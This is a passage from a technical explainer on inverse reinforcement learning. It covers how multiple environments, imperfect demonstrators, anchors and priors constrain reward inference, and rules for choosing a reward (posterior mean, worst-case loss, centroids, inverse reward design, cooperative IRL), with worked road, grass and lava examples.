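holds only when w or u is constant. The tildes mark the second expert's environment. Each side is a shaping term, so, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the condition means that no change to the reward except a constant can be shaping in both environments at once. With n states, there are 2n unknowns and the equations must have rank 2n − 1, which a computer can check before anyone records a demonstration.

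Two environments usually suffice because the number of equations grows with the number of actions, while the number of unknowns doesn't. But some pairs fail, such as two grids on which a vehicle must move up, down, left or right at every step. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, the vehicle always alternates between black and white, so adding 1 to the reward of black squares and subtracting 1/γ from white ones doesn't change its choices. Rearranging the walls doesn't help, as long as the vehicle can never stand still.

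In practice, the environments must also differ enough. If the second driver's γ were 0.89 instead of 0.5, an error of only 0.01 in the measured log odds would change the estimate of y by 1.

A deadline can replace a second environment. A driver with one move left before the task ends can't collect y, so the odds at the junction reveal x directly. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this, assuming the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows any final reward. When every move succeeds, the conditions hold if the vehicle can wait in its starting cell and reach every other cell, and the deadline allows one more move than the longest of these journeys requires.

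In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues also study experts who share a reward but act in different environments. They note that with only one expert, the observer can choose any value function. Maximum-margin planning also trains on many maps, but it treats its experts as optimal or nearly so. Cao and colleagues note that for optimal experts, even well-chosen environments determine the reward only up to scale and a constant.

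### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

If demonstrations are hard to collect and environments are easy to rearrange, the learner should choose the environment with care. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a softmax expert whose reward is a weighted sum of known features and whose degree of randomness is also known. For each environment on a list of candidates, the learner measures how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a small change in the weights. If the policy does not respond to some change, because the change amounts to reward shaping or affects only unreachable states, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it.

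The algorithm has two phases:

1. Cycle through all the environments until the estimate of the weights is reliable.
2. For each environment, compute how much it would reveal about the combinations of weights that are still most uncertain. Ask for demonstrations in the one that would reveal the most, update the estimate and repeat.

If every move succeeds and the expert's β is 1, then after n rounds of m trips each, the learner's loss in every environment on the list is at most proportional to d²/(nm), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent combinations of weights that these environments can reveal. The proof requires the first phase to take at most half the rounds and limits the number of trips per round. For a learner that only cycles through N environments, the analysis gives a bound proportional to dN/(nm), which is worse when N is larger than d. In an environment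 that isn't on the list, the learner may have an additional loss that further demonstrations on the list can't reduce.

Villin and colleagues tested this on random tasks with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from up to 10 environments and then faced 1,000 new ones. The table shows the largest loss in any of the new environments, multiplied by 100. The training environments all differed from one another to a similar degree in the first column, while in the second some were nearly alike and others very different.

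| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice, both phases | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Imitation designed to tolerate new dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

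The last two rows qualify the usual argument for learning a reward. When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the learned reward transferred worse than a cloned policy. IRL did better only after the learner had seen several environments.

In a second test, the learner chose among 100 mazes with 49 cells each. Active choice without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. It often chose mazes with no path to any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the simulated expert wanders at random, which reveals that all reachable cells have the same reward. A person might give up instead, so this strategy depends heavily on the softmax model. The simulated experts followed that model exactly. The version that performed best also has no proven guarantee.

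### Several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that each demonstrator k has a declared limit ε_k on how far their total reward falls short of the best possible, rather than using a softmax model. A reward is feasible if it keeps all the demonstrators within their limits.

Suppose one driver knows a short cut in the north and another knows one in the south. A reward that favours the long way round in the north would explain why the second driver takes it, but it could score the first driver's route too far below the best one. The only rewards that fit both drivers are those that rate both short cuts as reasonably good, although neither driver uses both.

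As in the dual form of maximum-margin planning, a value function v replaces the comparison with every policy. The learner looks for a reward r and a v that satisfy

(1 − γ) Σ p₀(s) v(s) − Σ ρ_k(s,a) r(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

and v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

Here ρ_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure multiplied by 1 − γ, so that it sums to 1. The rewards are non-negative and also sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the limits.

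Adding a demonstrator can shrink the feasible set but cannot enlarge it, as long as the declared limits are true. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share α of their time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, and their limit is below α divided by the number of pairs already visited. If 50 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends a fifth of their time on other pairs, a limit below 0.004 guarantees that the set shrinks.

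Two theorems describe when the remaining rewards make the truly optimal policy optimal, or nearly so. The first requires some average of the demonstrators' occupancy measures to be close to the optimal one, and their average limit to be small. The second requires that, for each badly wrong reward, some demonstrator is close to their limit under a correct reward and would exceed it under the wrong one. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal for the second theorem to apply. The limits therefore have to be tight, because a generous limit excludes very little.

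The researchers tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts. Each score is the amount by which the optimal policy falls short of the best possible total under the learned reward, so lower is better.

| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
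| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy barely improves in the last row because it favours what most demonstrators do, and nineteen of the twenty ignore any given portal. However, a constant reward would score zero, the best possible result on this measure, because it makes every policy optimal. Kim and colleagues avoid constant rewards by choosing the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse.

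Their second test is more informative because a constant reward would score only 50 per cent. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to judge answers from their examples. It preferred the correct answer to one containing a single mistake 64 per cent of the time after learning from one demonstrator, and 75 per cent after learning from all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent. The approach's main weakness is that someone has to supply the limits. If these are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data.

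### Simple explanations

Prior beliefs about the reward can shrink the set as well. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, begin with an agent that moves from A to B, which could be because it likes B or because it dislikes A. They study rewards that may change at every time step, which adds a free value for every state at every step, and look for the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the final step and extends a single reward backwards for as long as it can explain the policy, then starts a new one. They prove that this gives the fewest possible changes.

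This preference for simplicity works within a fixed model of the expert, but that model may be in doubt. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that two explanations of a driver's behaviour lead to the same softmax policy. The driver may deliberately vary their choices, or may always make the best choice given passing considerations that the observer can't see, such as a sudden wish for coffee. No record of states and actions can distinguish these explanations. Both imply the same reward, but an unusual choice is a sacrifice under the first and exactly what the driver wanted under the second.

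### When the expert's rationality is unknown

In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked what an observer can learn without any model of the expert's mistakes. They described a person as a reward and a *planner*, any rule that turns rewards into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. A driver who wrongly believes a bridge is closed, for example, has the same policy as one who plans well and dislikes the bridge.

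Three extreme pairs fit any expert who always acts the same way in the same state:

- A perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for each action the expert takes and 0 for all others.
- A planner that ignores its reward and always produces the expert's policy, with a reward of zero.
- A planner that always chooses the *worst* policy for its reward, with the first reward multiplied by −1.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these three pairs, however contrived they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so no pair's program can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each of the three extreme pairs needs only that program and a few extra lines, which puts it within a fixed number of bits of the simplest possible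 explanation. A true account of a person, which separates what they want from the mistakes they make, contains more information than the policy and may well be longer.

The theorem removes the reason to expect that simplicity will pick the right pair. It doesn't prove that simplicity always picks the wrong one, because the fixed number of bits depends on the programming language. Adding more environments doesn't solve the problem, because one can treat the environment as part of the state and build the same three pairs again. The result of Cao and colleagues avoids this problem only because it assumes a particular planner.

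One reply is that people are not arbitrarily irrational. Stating a limit on how far the expert falls short of the best policy rules out the third pair, since the expert does as badly as possible under the reversed reward. But the expert is optimal under the other two rewards, so they satisfy any limit. Knowing that some other policy is much worse, as in Kim and colleagues' work, rules out the zero reward, but not a reward for doing whatever the demonstrators did. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer has to bring in assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because the observer can't infer them from behaviour.

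A limit on the expert's irrationality is more useful when the observer already has a roughly correct planner. Villin and colleagues report that their guarantees still hold for an expert who departs from the softmax model, with an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best softmax policy. An observer who can bound this shortfall can therefore bound the extra error.

In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied which errors in modelling the expert are harmless. A wrong value for the expert's randomness only rescales the learned reward. A softmax model of single actions also leads to the right policy in the same environment if the expert's most frequent actions are the best ones, because the fitted reward makes the most frequent action the best. The reward can still be wrong about how much better one action is than another. There is no such guarantee when the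 discount factor or the dynamics are wrong, and in 2024 Skalse and Abate showed that even slight errors in the model can lead to large errors in the reward.

The two drivers at the junction show how this can happen. Their true discount factors were 0.9 and 0.5, and both received x = 0.2 for turning left and y = 2 a step later. Suppose the observer believes that the second driver's factor is 0.7. The equations become x + 0.9y = 2 and x + 0.7y = 1.2, which give x = −1.6 and y = 4. The observer concludes that both drivers dislike turning left and do it only for what comes afterwards. This reward reproduces both drivers' choices exactly, so more recordings at the junction would not expose the mistake.

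## Which reward to adopt: proposals from 2007 to 2026

Even with the right model of the expert, an observer usually finds a set of rewards that fit, and a robot still has to pick a route. The choice of reward hardly matters in the expert's own environment. Every feasible reward makes the expert's policy optimal, so a robot that follows this policy does as well as the expert whichever reward is the true one. The only danger is that the robot adopts a reward, such as zero, under which other policies are also optimal, and follows one of those instead. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that many well-known methods could ignore the ambiguity because their purpose was imitation.

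Some changes to the task are also harmless. On the first road-and-grass map, the expert took route A (six road cells) over route B (four grass cells) and route C (three road cells and two grass cells). This choice implies that grass costs at least 1.5 times as much as road. If a fallen tree now blocks A, the same ratio ensures that C costs no more than B under all feasible costs.

On a second map, the planner can cross either 15 road cells or 4 grass cells. The road has the lower total cost only if a grass cell costs more than 3.75 times as much as a road cell. Ratios of 2 and 5 both fit the expert's behaviour on the first map, but a planner takes the grass if the ratio is 2 and the road if it is 5. Feasible rewards can also lead to different plans when the dynamics change, for example because of ice, or when someone adds a constraint, such as a fuel limit.

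### Any reward that fits, and the largest margin

The simplest rule is to take any feasible reward r̃ and plan as if it were the expert's:

π̂ = the best policy for r̃ in the new environment.

In effect, maximum-entropy IRL picks whichever reward its optimiser settles on from the many that fit equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call such methods overly optimistic. These methods are certain to succeed only if the chosen reward happens to be the expert's own, and in experiments they have often transferred badly.

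Maximum-margin planning selects the smallest weights that meet every margin on the training maps. This rule is well justified in the expert's environment, because the margins rule out ties and protect the route against small errors in the costs. The justification doesn't extend to other environments, so Lazzati and Metelli classify the margin as a heuristic for imitation.

On the second map, the margin costs of 0.1 for road and 1.15 for grass give the road route a cost of 1.5 and the grass route a cost of 4.6, so the vehicle takes the road. If the engineer had set the minimum road cost at 0.5, the program would have returned 0.5 for road and 1.75 for grass. The road route would then cost 7.5 and the grass route 7.0, so the vehicle would take the grass. The engineer sets this minimum to stop the vehicle from circling, and it doesn't reflect what the driver wants.

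### The posterior mean

Bayesian IRL gives each reward a probability instead of choosing one. Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007 how to act on such a distribution. The policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the mean reward:

π̂ = argmax over π of V^π(E[R]).

If the true reward is R, a policy π loses V*(R) − V^π(R). The first term doesn't depend on π, so minimising the expected loss means maximising E[V^π(R)]. Value is linear in the reward, so E[V^π(R)] = V^π(E[R]). A learner can therefore average the sampled rewards, then plan once for the average. Lazzati and Metelli show that the argument also holds in a new environment and under constraints.

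The most probable reward would be a poorer choice than the mean when the posterior has several peaks. Ramachandran and Amir give the example of an expert who keeps returning to a state from which the next move leads at random to any of three places. Any of the three could be what attracts the expert. Choosing the most probable reward commits the learner to one of them, while the mean gives some value to each.

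In the road-and-grass example, suppose that each cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The costs that fit the expert's choice form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 1), where the road cost comes first. The posterior mean is the triangle's centre of gravity, which gives a road cost of 2/9 and a grass cost of 2/3. With these costs, the road route on the second map costs 3.33 and the grass route 2.67, so the vehicle takes the grass. Forty per cent of the feasible costs would favour the road, but the road saves an average of 1.33 in those cases and costs an average of 2.00 more in the others.

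The mean also depends on the scale of each reward, which can't be inferred from an optimal expert's behaviour. Suppose the costs of road and grass are equally likely to be 0.2 and 1 or 0.6 and 1. Their means are 0.4 and 1, which favour the grass route, with a total cost of 4 against 6 for the road. Multiplying the first pair by 10 gives 2 and 10, which describes the same driving but changes the means to 1.3 and 5.5. These favour the road, with a total cost of 19.5 against 22 for the grass. This problem doesn't arise with a softmax expert if the observer knows how random the expert is, because the scale can then be inferred from the behaviour.

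### The smallest worst-case loss

In January 2025, Lazzati and Metelli proposed a rule that needs no probabilities. The learner knows only that the true reward lies somewhere in the feasible set, and prepares for the worst one:

π̂ = argmin over π of max over feasible r of [ V*(r) − V^π(r) ],

with all values computed in the new environment. The actual loss can't exceed the result of this calculation, so an engineer learns before deployment how badly the policy could do. If the figure is too high, the demonstrations don't contain enough information for the task.

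This is more flexible than the test by Skalse and colleagues, under which a data source is good enough only if all the rewards that fit it lead to the same result. Suppose one feasible reward gives two actions 1 and 0, and another gives them 0.9 and 1. The best actions differ, but always taking the first action loses at most 0.1. (Lazzati and Metelli recommend an even mixture of the two actions in a case like this. That would lose 0.5 under the first reward. The best mixture takes the first action 91 per cent of the time.)

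On the second map, taking the grass loses at most 4, which happens if road costs 0 and grass costs 1. Taking the road loses at most 6, which happens if road costs 2/3 and grass costs 1. The rule therefore favours the grass. If the vehicle may choose at random, taking the road on 40 per cent of trips reduces the largest expected loss to 2.4.

Scaling up a feasible reward always gives another one, so without a bound on the rewards, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy, and the rule can't choose between them. But the bound affects the answer, as it does for the posterior mean. In both rows of this table, road costs between 0 and 1, and the expert made the same choice on the first map:

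| Highest possible grass cost | Mean cost: road route, grass route | Largest loss: road route, grass route | Choice under both rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.33, 2.67 | 4 for grass, 6 for road | Grass |
| 3 | 6.67, 7.33 | 12 for grass, 9 for road | Road |

The worst-case rule also depends on how competent the observer believes the expert to be. If the driver's route on the first map might have cost up to 1 more than the best one, the largest loss from taking the road on the second map rises from 6 to 8.5 (with grass costing at most 1). According to Lazzati and Metelli, a stricter assumption about the expert lowers the loss that the learner can calculate, but if the assumption is false, it adds an error that nobody can calculate.

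In their September paper, the same two researchers say the worst-case rule may be too conservative. It is also hard to compute in general, because finding the worst reward means maximising a convex function, which can have many separate peaks.

### Estimating a preference

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the worst-case rule to an easier question, which is how much more the expert values one policy than another:

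1. Estimate the occupancy measures of the policies from recordings, and the dynamics of the environments in which the demonstrations took place.
2. Find the smallest difference m and the largest difference M in value that any feasible reward gives the two policies.
3. Return the midpoint, (M + m)/2, with a guaranteed error of at most (M − m)/2.

The second step is a pair of convex problems, which the algorithm solves by alternating subgradient steps on the reward and on a set of penalties for breaking the constraints. The guarantee holds up to an error that shrinks as the data grow, and it is exact with unlimited data. On the second map, the road route costs between 4 less and 6 more than the grass route, so the answer is 1 more, give or take 5.

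The researchers illustrated the algorithm with a simulated road that has balls, squares and triangles in its three lanes. A simulated person, Alice, values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The learner had to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left, a difference of 0.39. It received one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trips. The feasible differences ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned 0.20, which was guaranteed to be within 0.82 of the true value. A learner that used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

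### When the best reward contradicts the expert

If a learner has to pass a single reward to a planner, the reward with the smallest worst-case loss may lie outside the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a single decision between three actions. One feasible reward gives the actions 1, 0 and 0.5, another gives them 0, 1 and 0.5, and every blend of the two is also feasible. Always taking the third action loses at most 0.5, while either of the others can lose 1, but no feasible reward makes the third action strictly better than both others.

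The same thing happens on the second map if it has a third, mixed route with eight road cells and two grass cells. When both costs lie between 0 and 1, the mixed route loses at most 3.33, compared with 4 for the grass route and 6 for the road route. But it is slightly worse than the average of the other two, so no positive costs make it the lowest-cost route. A planner would choose it if the vehicle *earned* 1 for each road cell and 3.7 for each grass cell, because the totals would then be 15.4 for the mixed route, 15 for the road and 14.8 for the grass. But on the first map, this reward would make the expert's route the worst of the three.

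Such a reward may be a good setting for a planner, but it is a false description of the driver. A biologist couldn't use it to learn what an animal values. Applying the rule also requires knowing the new environment in advance, since the best reward for one map may be a poor one for the next.

### Giving every policy equal weight

In September 2025, Lazzati and Metelli proposed averaging over rewards as a compromise between trusting one reward and planning for the worst case. They had no prior knowledge of which rewards were more likely, and they found that a uniform prior over rewards, the usual neutral choice, favours some behaviours over others.

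For example, a vehicle can wait in a car park for ever or drive into a field with no exit, where it can circle left or right. When γ is close to 1, nearly all the value comes from whatever the vehicle does for ever, so the rewards that matter are those for waiting, circling left and circling right. If these three rewards are independent and uniform, the highest is for circling two times out of three. Before seeing any demonstration, an observer with this prior therefore expects the expert to drive into the field. A complete policy also specifies what to do in the field, so there are four deterministic policies. The two that leave the car park have a probability of 1/3 each, and the two that stay have 1/6 each.

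To remove this bias, the researchers limit the value of each state and the gap for each rejected action, rather than the rewards. Together, these values and gaps determine a reward under which the expert is optimal. The researchers give equal weight to all rewards whose values and gaps stay within the limits, with a correction for the dynamics. Every deterministic policy then has the same prior probability.

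The average of the feasible rewards, their *centroid*, now has a simple formula. The values are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average to zero, and the gaps average to the same number for every rejected action. After rescaling, the centroid in the states that the expert visits is

- for an optimal expert: 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other
- for a causal-entropy expert: ln π(a|s)
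- for Bayesian IRL's softmax expert: ln [ π(a|s) / max over b of π(b|s) ].

The two softmax formulas assume the expert can reach every state. For an optimal expert, the algorithm only has to list the states and actions in the recordings. It gives every action in an unvisited state the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions. If the expert visits 100 states and the rarest appears on a tenth of trips, about 76 trips are enough to recover the exact centroid with 95 per cent confidence. The softmax formulas need more data because the learner has to estimate probabilities.

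These rewards amount to an instruction to copy the expert. Armstrong and Mindermann had used one that gives 1 for whatever the expert does as an extreme explanation of behaviour. Fu and colleagues had designed adversarial IRL to avoid the reward ln π(a|s). Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this earlier work and argue that the average is justified when no further information is available.

Their simulations used 10 × 10 grids. The expert moved right for a few cells and stopped. In the new environment, each arrow moved the vehicle in the opposite direction. The policies computed from the centroids tended to repeat the expert's actions wherever the expert had been. The reward depends on the arrow pressed, not the direction of travel, so pressing "right" in those cells still earns the full reward when it moves the vehicle left. The simulations don't show how much these policies would lose under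 an expert's true reward.

Copying the expert is reasonable if nothing links one cell to another, but features such as grass link cells on different maps. The closed-form centroid doesn't use features, so it gives every move the same reward on a new map whose cells the expert has never seen.

Giving policies equal weight is also not clearly more neutral than giving rewards equal weight. If drivers' tastes vary independently from place to place, more drivers will prefer the field, as the uniform prior over rewards predicts. Lazzati and Metelli present their prior as a mathematical tool, not a belief about the expert. They also show that it may favour some policies in the new environment even though it weights them all equally in the old one.

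### Anchoring the reward

Economists often settle the question by assuming that they know the reward of one action. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an *anchor policy* μ, whose average reward in each state is a known number g(s):

Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s) for every state s.

A softmax expert's behaviour determines the reward except for one free value per state. Fixing the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor, adds one equation per state, so exactly one reward remains. In medicine, the anchor might be giving no treatment, with a reward of zero.

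This works if the anchor is right. If it is wrong, the reward still reproduces the expert's behaviour in the original environment but may mislead a planner elsewhere. In the earlier junction example, turning left was worth x at once and y a step later, and the behaviour of a driver with γ = 0.9 showed only that x + 0.9y = 2. An observer who assumes that y = 0 infers that x = 2, but the true values were x = 0.2 and y = 2. For a driver with γ = 0.5, the mistaken reward makes turning left worth 2 in total instead of 1.2.

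Hao and colleagues take the anchor as given and study how errors in the learned reward affect planning in the new environment. A "modular" learner first estimates the reward and then plans with it, so any error in the estimate carries over into the planning. Their "coupled" learner solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of that error. Limited data about the dynamics still causes errors in both learners. They call their approach minimax because one part of the algorithm proposes values and another looks for the places where those values most violate the Bellman equations; the term doesn't refer to a worst-case reward.

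The researchers tested both learners on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and eight combinations of treatments. The new environment had different dynamics, discounting and randomness. The learners had 2,500 episodes from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one. In the table, regret is the value that a policy loses compared with the best one:

| Weight on randomness in the new environment | Squared error in state values: modular, coupled | Regret: modular, coupled |
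| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 83.4, 6.7 | 0.171, 0.168 |
| 0.2 | 72.8, 6.3 | 0.0595, 0.0570 |
| 0.4 | 22.6, 2.9 | 0.0554, 0.0546 |

The coupled learner estimated values far more accurately, but its decisions were only slightly better, with 1 to 4 per cent less regret. A variant of it had more than three times the modular learner's reward error (18.6 against 5.6), but its regret in the first row's setting was also 0.168. The accuracy of a learned reward was therefore a poor guide to the quality of the policy.

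### A reward as evidence

All the rules so far produce a single reward or policy, and averaging over possible rewards can hide a danger. Suppose the vehicle meets lava, which was on none of the training maps. The direct route crosses three lava cells, and a detour takes ten road cells at a cost of 0.1 each. If a lava cell is equally likely to have any cost from −1 to 1, its mean cost is 0, so a planner that uses the mean sends the vehicle through the lava to save 1. Maximum-margin planning makes the same mistake because neither the planned routes nor the expert's routes contain lava in training, so the weight on lava stays at zero.

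Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that engineers write a reward by hand with certain environments in mind, so a robot should treat it as evidence of what the engineer wants in those environments, not as a definition that applies everywhere. In their example, a robot encounters lava, which the engineer had not considered when writing the reward.

Let w̃ be the weights that the engineer wrote, and φ̃ the feature totals that a robot collects on the training map when it follows them. The model assumes that an engineer whose true weights are w tends to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

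P(w̃|w) ∝ e^(βw·φ̃),

where β measures how good the engineer is at designing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(w|w̃) ∝ P(w) e^(βw·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up e^(βw·φ) over all the rewards that the engineer could have written. Each term requires a separate planning run. One approximation uses a sample of rewards. Another replaces Z with a sum over paths, as in maximum-entropy IRL. The robot then behaves as if it had watched β demonstrations of what the written reward leads to on the training map.

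No path on that map crosses lava, so the weight on lava cancels out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot remains as uncertain about that weight as before, whatever number the engineer assigned to it.

The robot then plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to do this, such as maximising the worst-case reward of each state or of each whole route. In the example, the lava route could carry a penalty of 3, so the robot takes the detour. The robot can also compare every reward with that of a reference set of features, which helps because behaviour may not reveal a constant added to all rewards.

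Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on small grids. A robot that took the written reward literally drove through the lava, while the cautious robot went round it, even when the engineer had given it no lava feature. In another test, some cells matched the target on one sensor and grass on another, although the two sensors' readings had always been consistent in training. The literal robot drove to these cells, and the cautious one went to a target that matched on both sensors.

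*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the engineer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. Its robot plans with the posterior mean, so it isn't cautious about uncertain rewards unless the engineer adds that.

### A human who teaches

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) question whether a robot should adopt a person's reward as its own at all. A robot that watches its owner in the morning may correctly infer that coffee is valuable, but its goal should be for its owner to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. The researchers model this as a game in which the human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what that reward is. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible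 rewards.

In this game, the human expert's best demonstration often differs from the action that earns the most immediate reward. Suppose a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1.00, so an expert makes two staples. A robot that expects expert behaviour infers only that θ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

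The researchers also simulated navigation on a grid with 500 random rewards, using a robot that learned by maximum-entropy IRL. With three features, the robot fell short of the best possible total reward by 11.3 after expert demonstrations and by 0.2 after teaching demonstrations. With ten features, the shortfalls were 16.1 and 4.3. In the paper's example, the expert went straight to the best place and stayed there, while the teacher also visited another good place. The teacher was a program that knew how the robot learns, and real people may teach less well.

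Teaching can also mislead a learner that isn't designed to account for it. If a driver makes a detour to show the robot a good road, maximum-margin planning treats the detour as the best way to the goal.

In the two-phase version of the game, uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only while it can still learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extend Ramachandran and Amir's result by proving that once the robot is on its own, its best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean reward. A robot alone on the second map would take the grass, as if it were certain that the costs were 2/9 and 2/3. It would also drive into the lava, and to avoid that it needs either a cautious planning rule or someone to ask.

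### The costs of caution and of asking

A cautious robot takes a detour around an unfamiliar surface even when the surface is safe. If the surface is fresh asphalt with a penalty of 0.1 per cell, the direct route has a total penalty of 0.3 and the detour has 1. The robot still takes the detour on every trip, and because it never drives on the asphalt, it never learns that the direct route is better.

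Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the full cooperative game to a planning problem for a single agent that can't see part of the state. The number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible rewards, so a map of a million cells and 100 candidate rewards gives 100 million. Solving this problem is exponentially easier than solving a general cooperative game with private information, but still very difficult. The reduction assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint strategy beforehand.

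Demonstrations may not show how heavily the reward penalises gathering information, because the expert may never have needed to gather any. A driver who can see that a bridge is open doesn't slow down to check. A robot with poorer sensors should slow down, but it won't learn to by copying the driver. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) deals with this by keeping the whole posterior over rewards and planning with it, though an engineer has to supply a prior for the exploration penalty.

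When a robot can ask questions, Lazzati and Metelli suggest asking the one that most reduces the worst-case loss even if it gets the least helpful answer. On the second map, one could ask the driver, "Would you cross three road cells to avoid one grass cell?" If the answer is yes, taking the road loses at most 1. If the answer is no, the grass route certainly has the lower cost. With both costs between 0 and 1, the question reduces the largest possible loss from 4 to at most 1.

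The average benefit is smaller. If costs are uniformly distributed, both answers are equally likely, and asking lowers the expected cost of the trip from 2.67 to 2.17. For a single trip, the question is worth asking only if answering it costs the driver less than 0.5, half the highest possible cost of a grass cell, but a robot that makes the same trip every day needs to ask only once.
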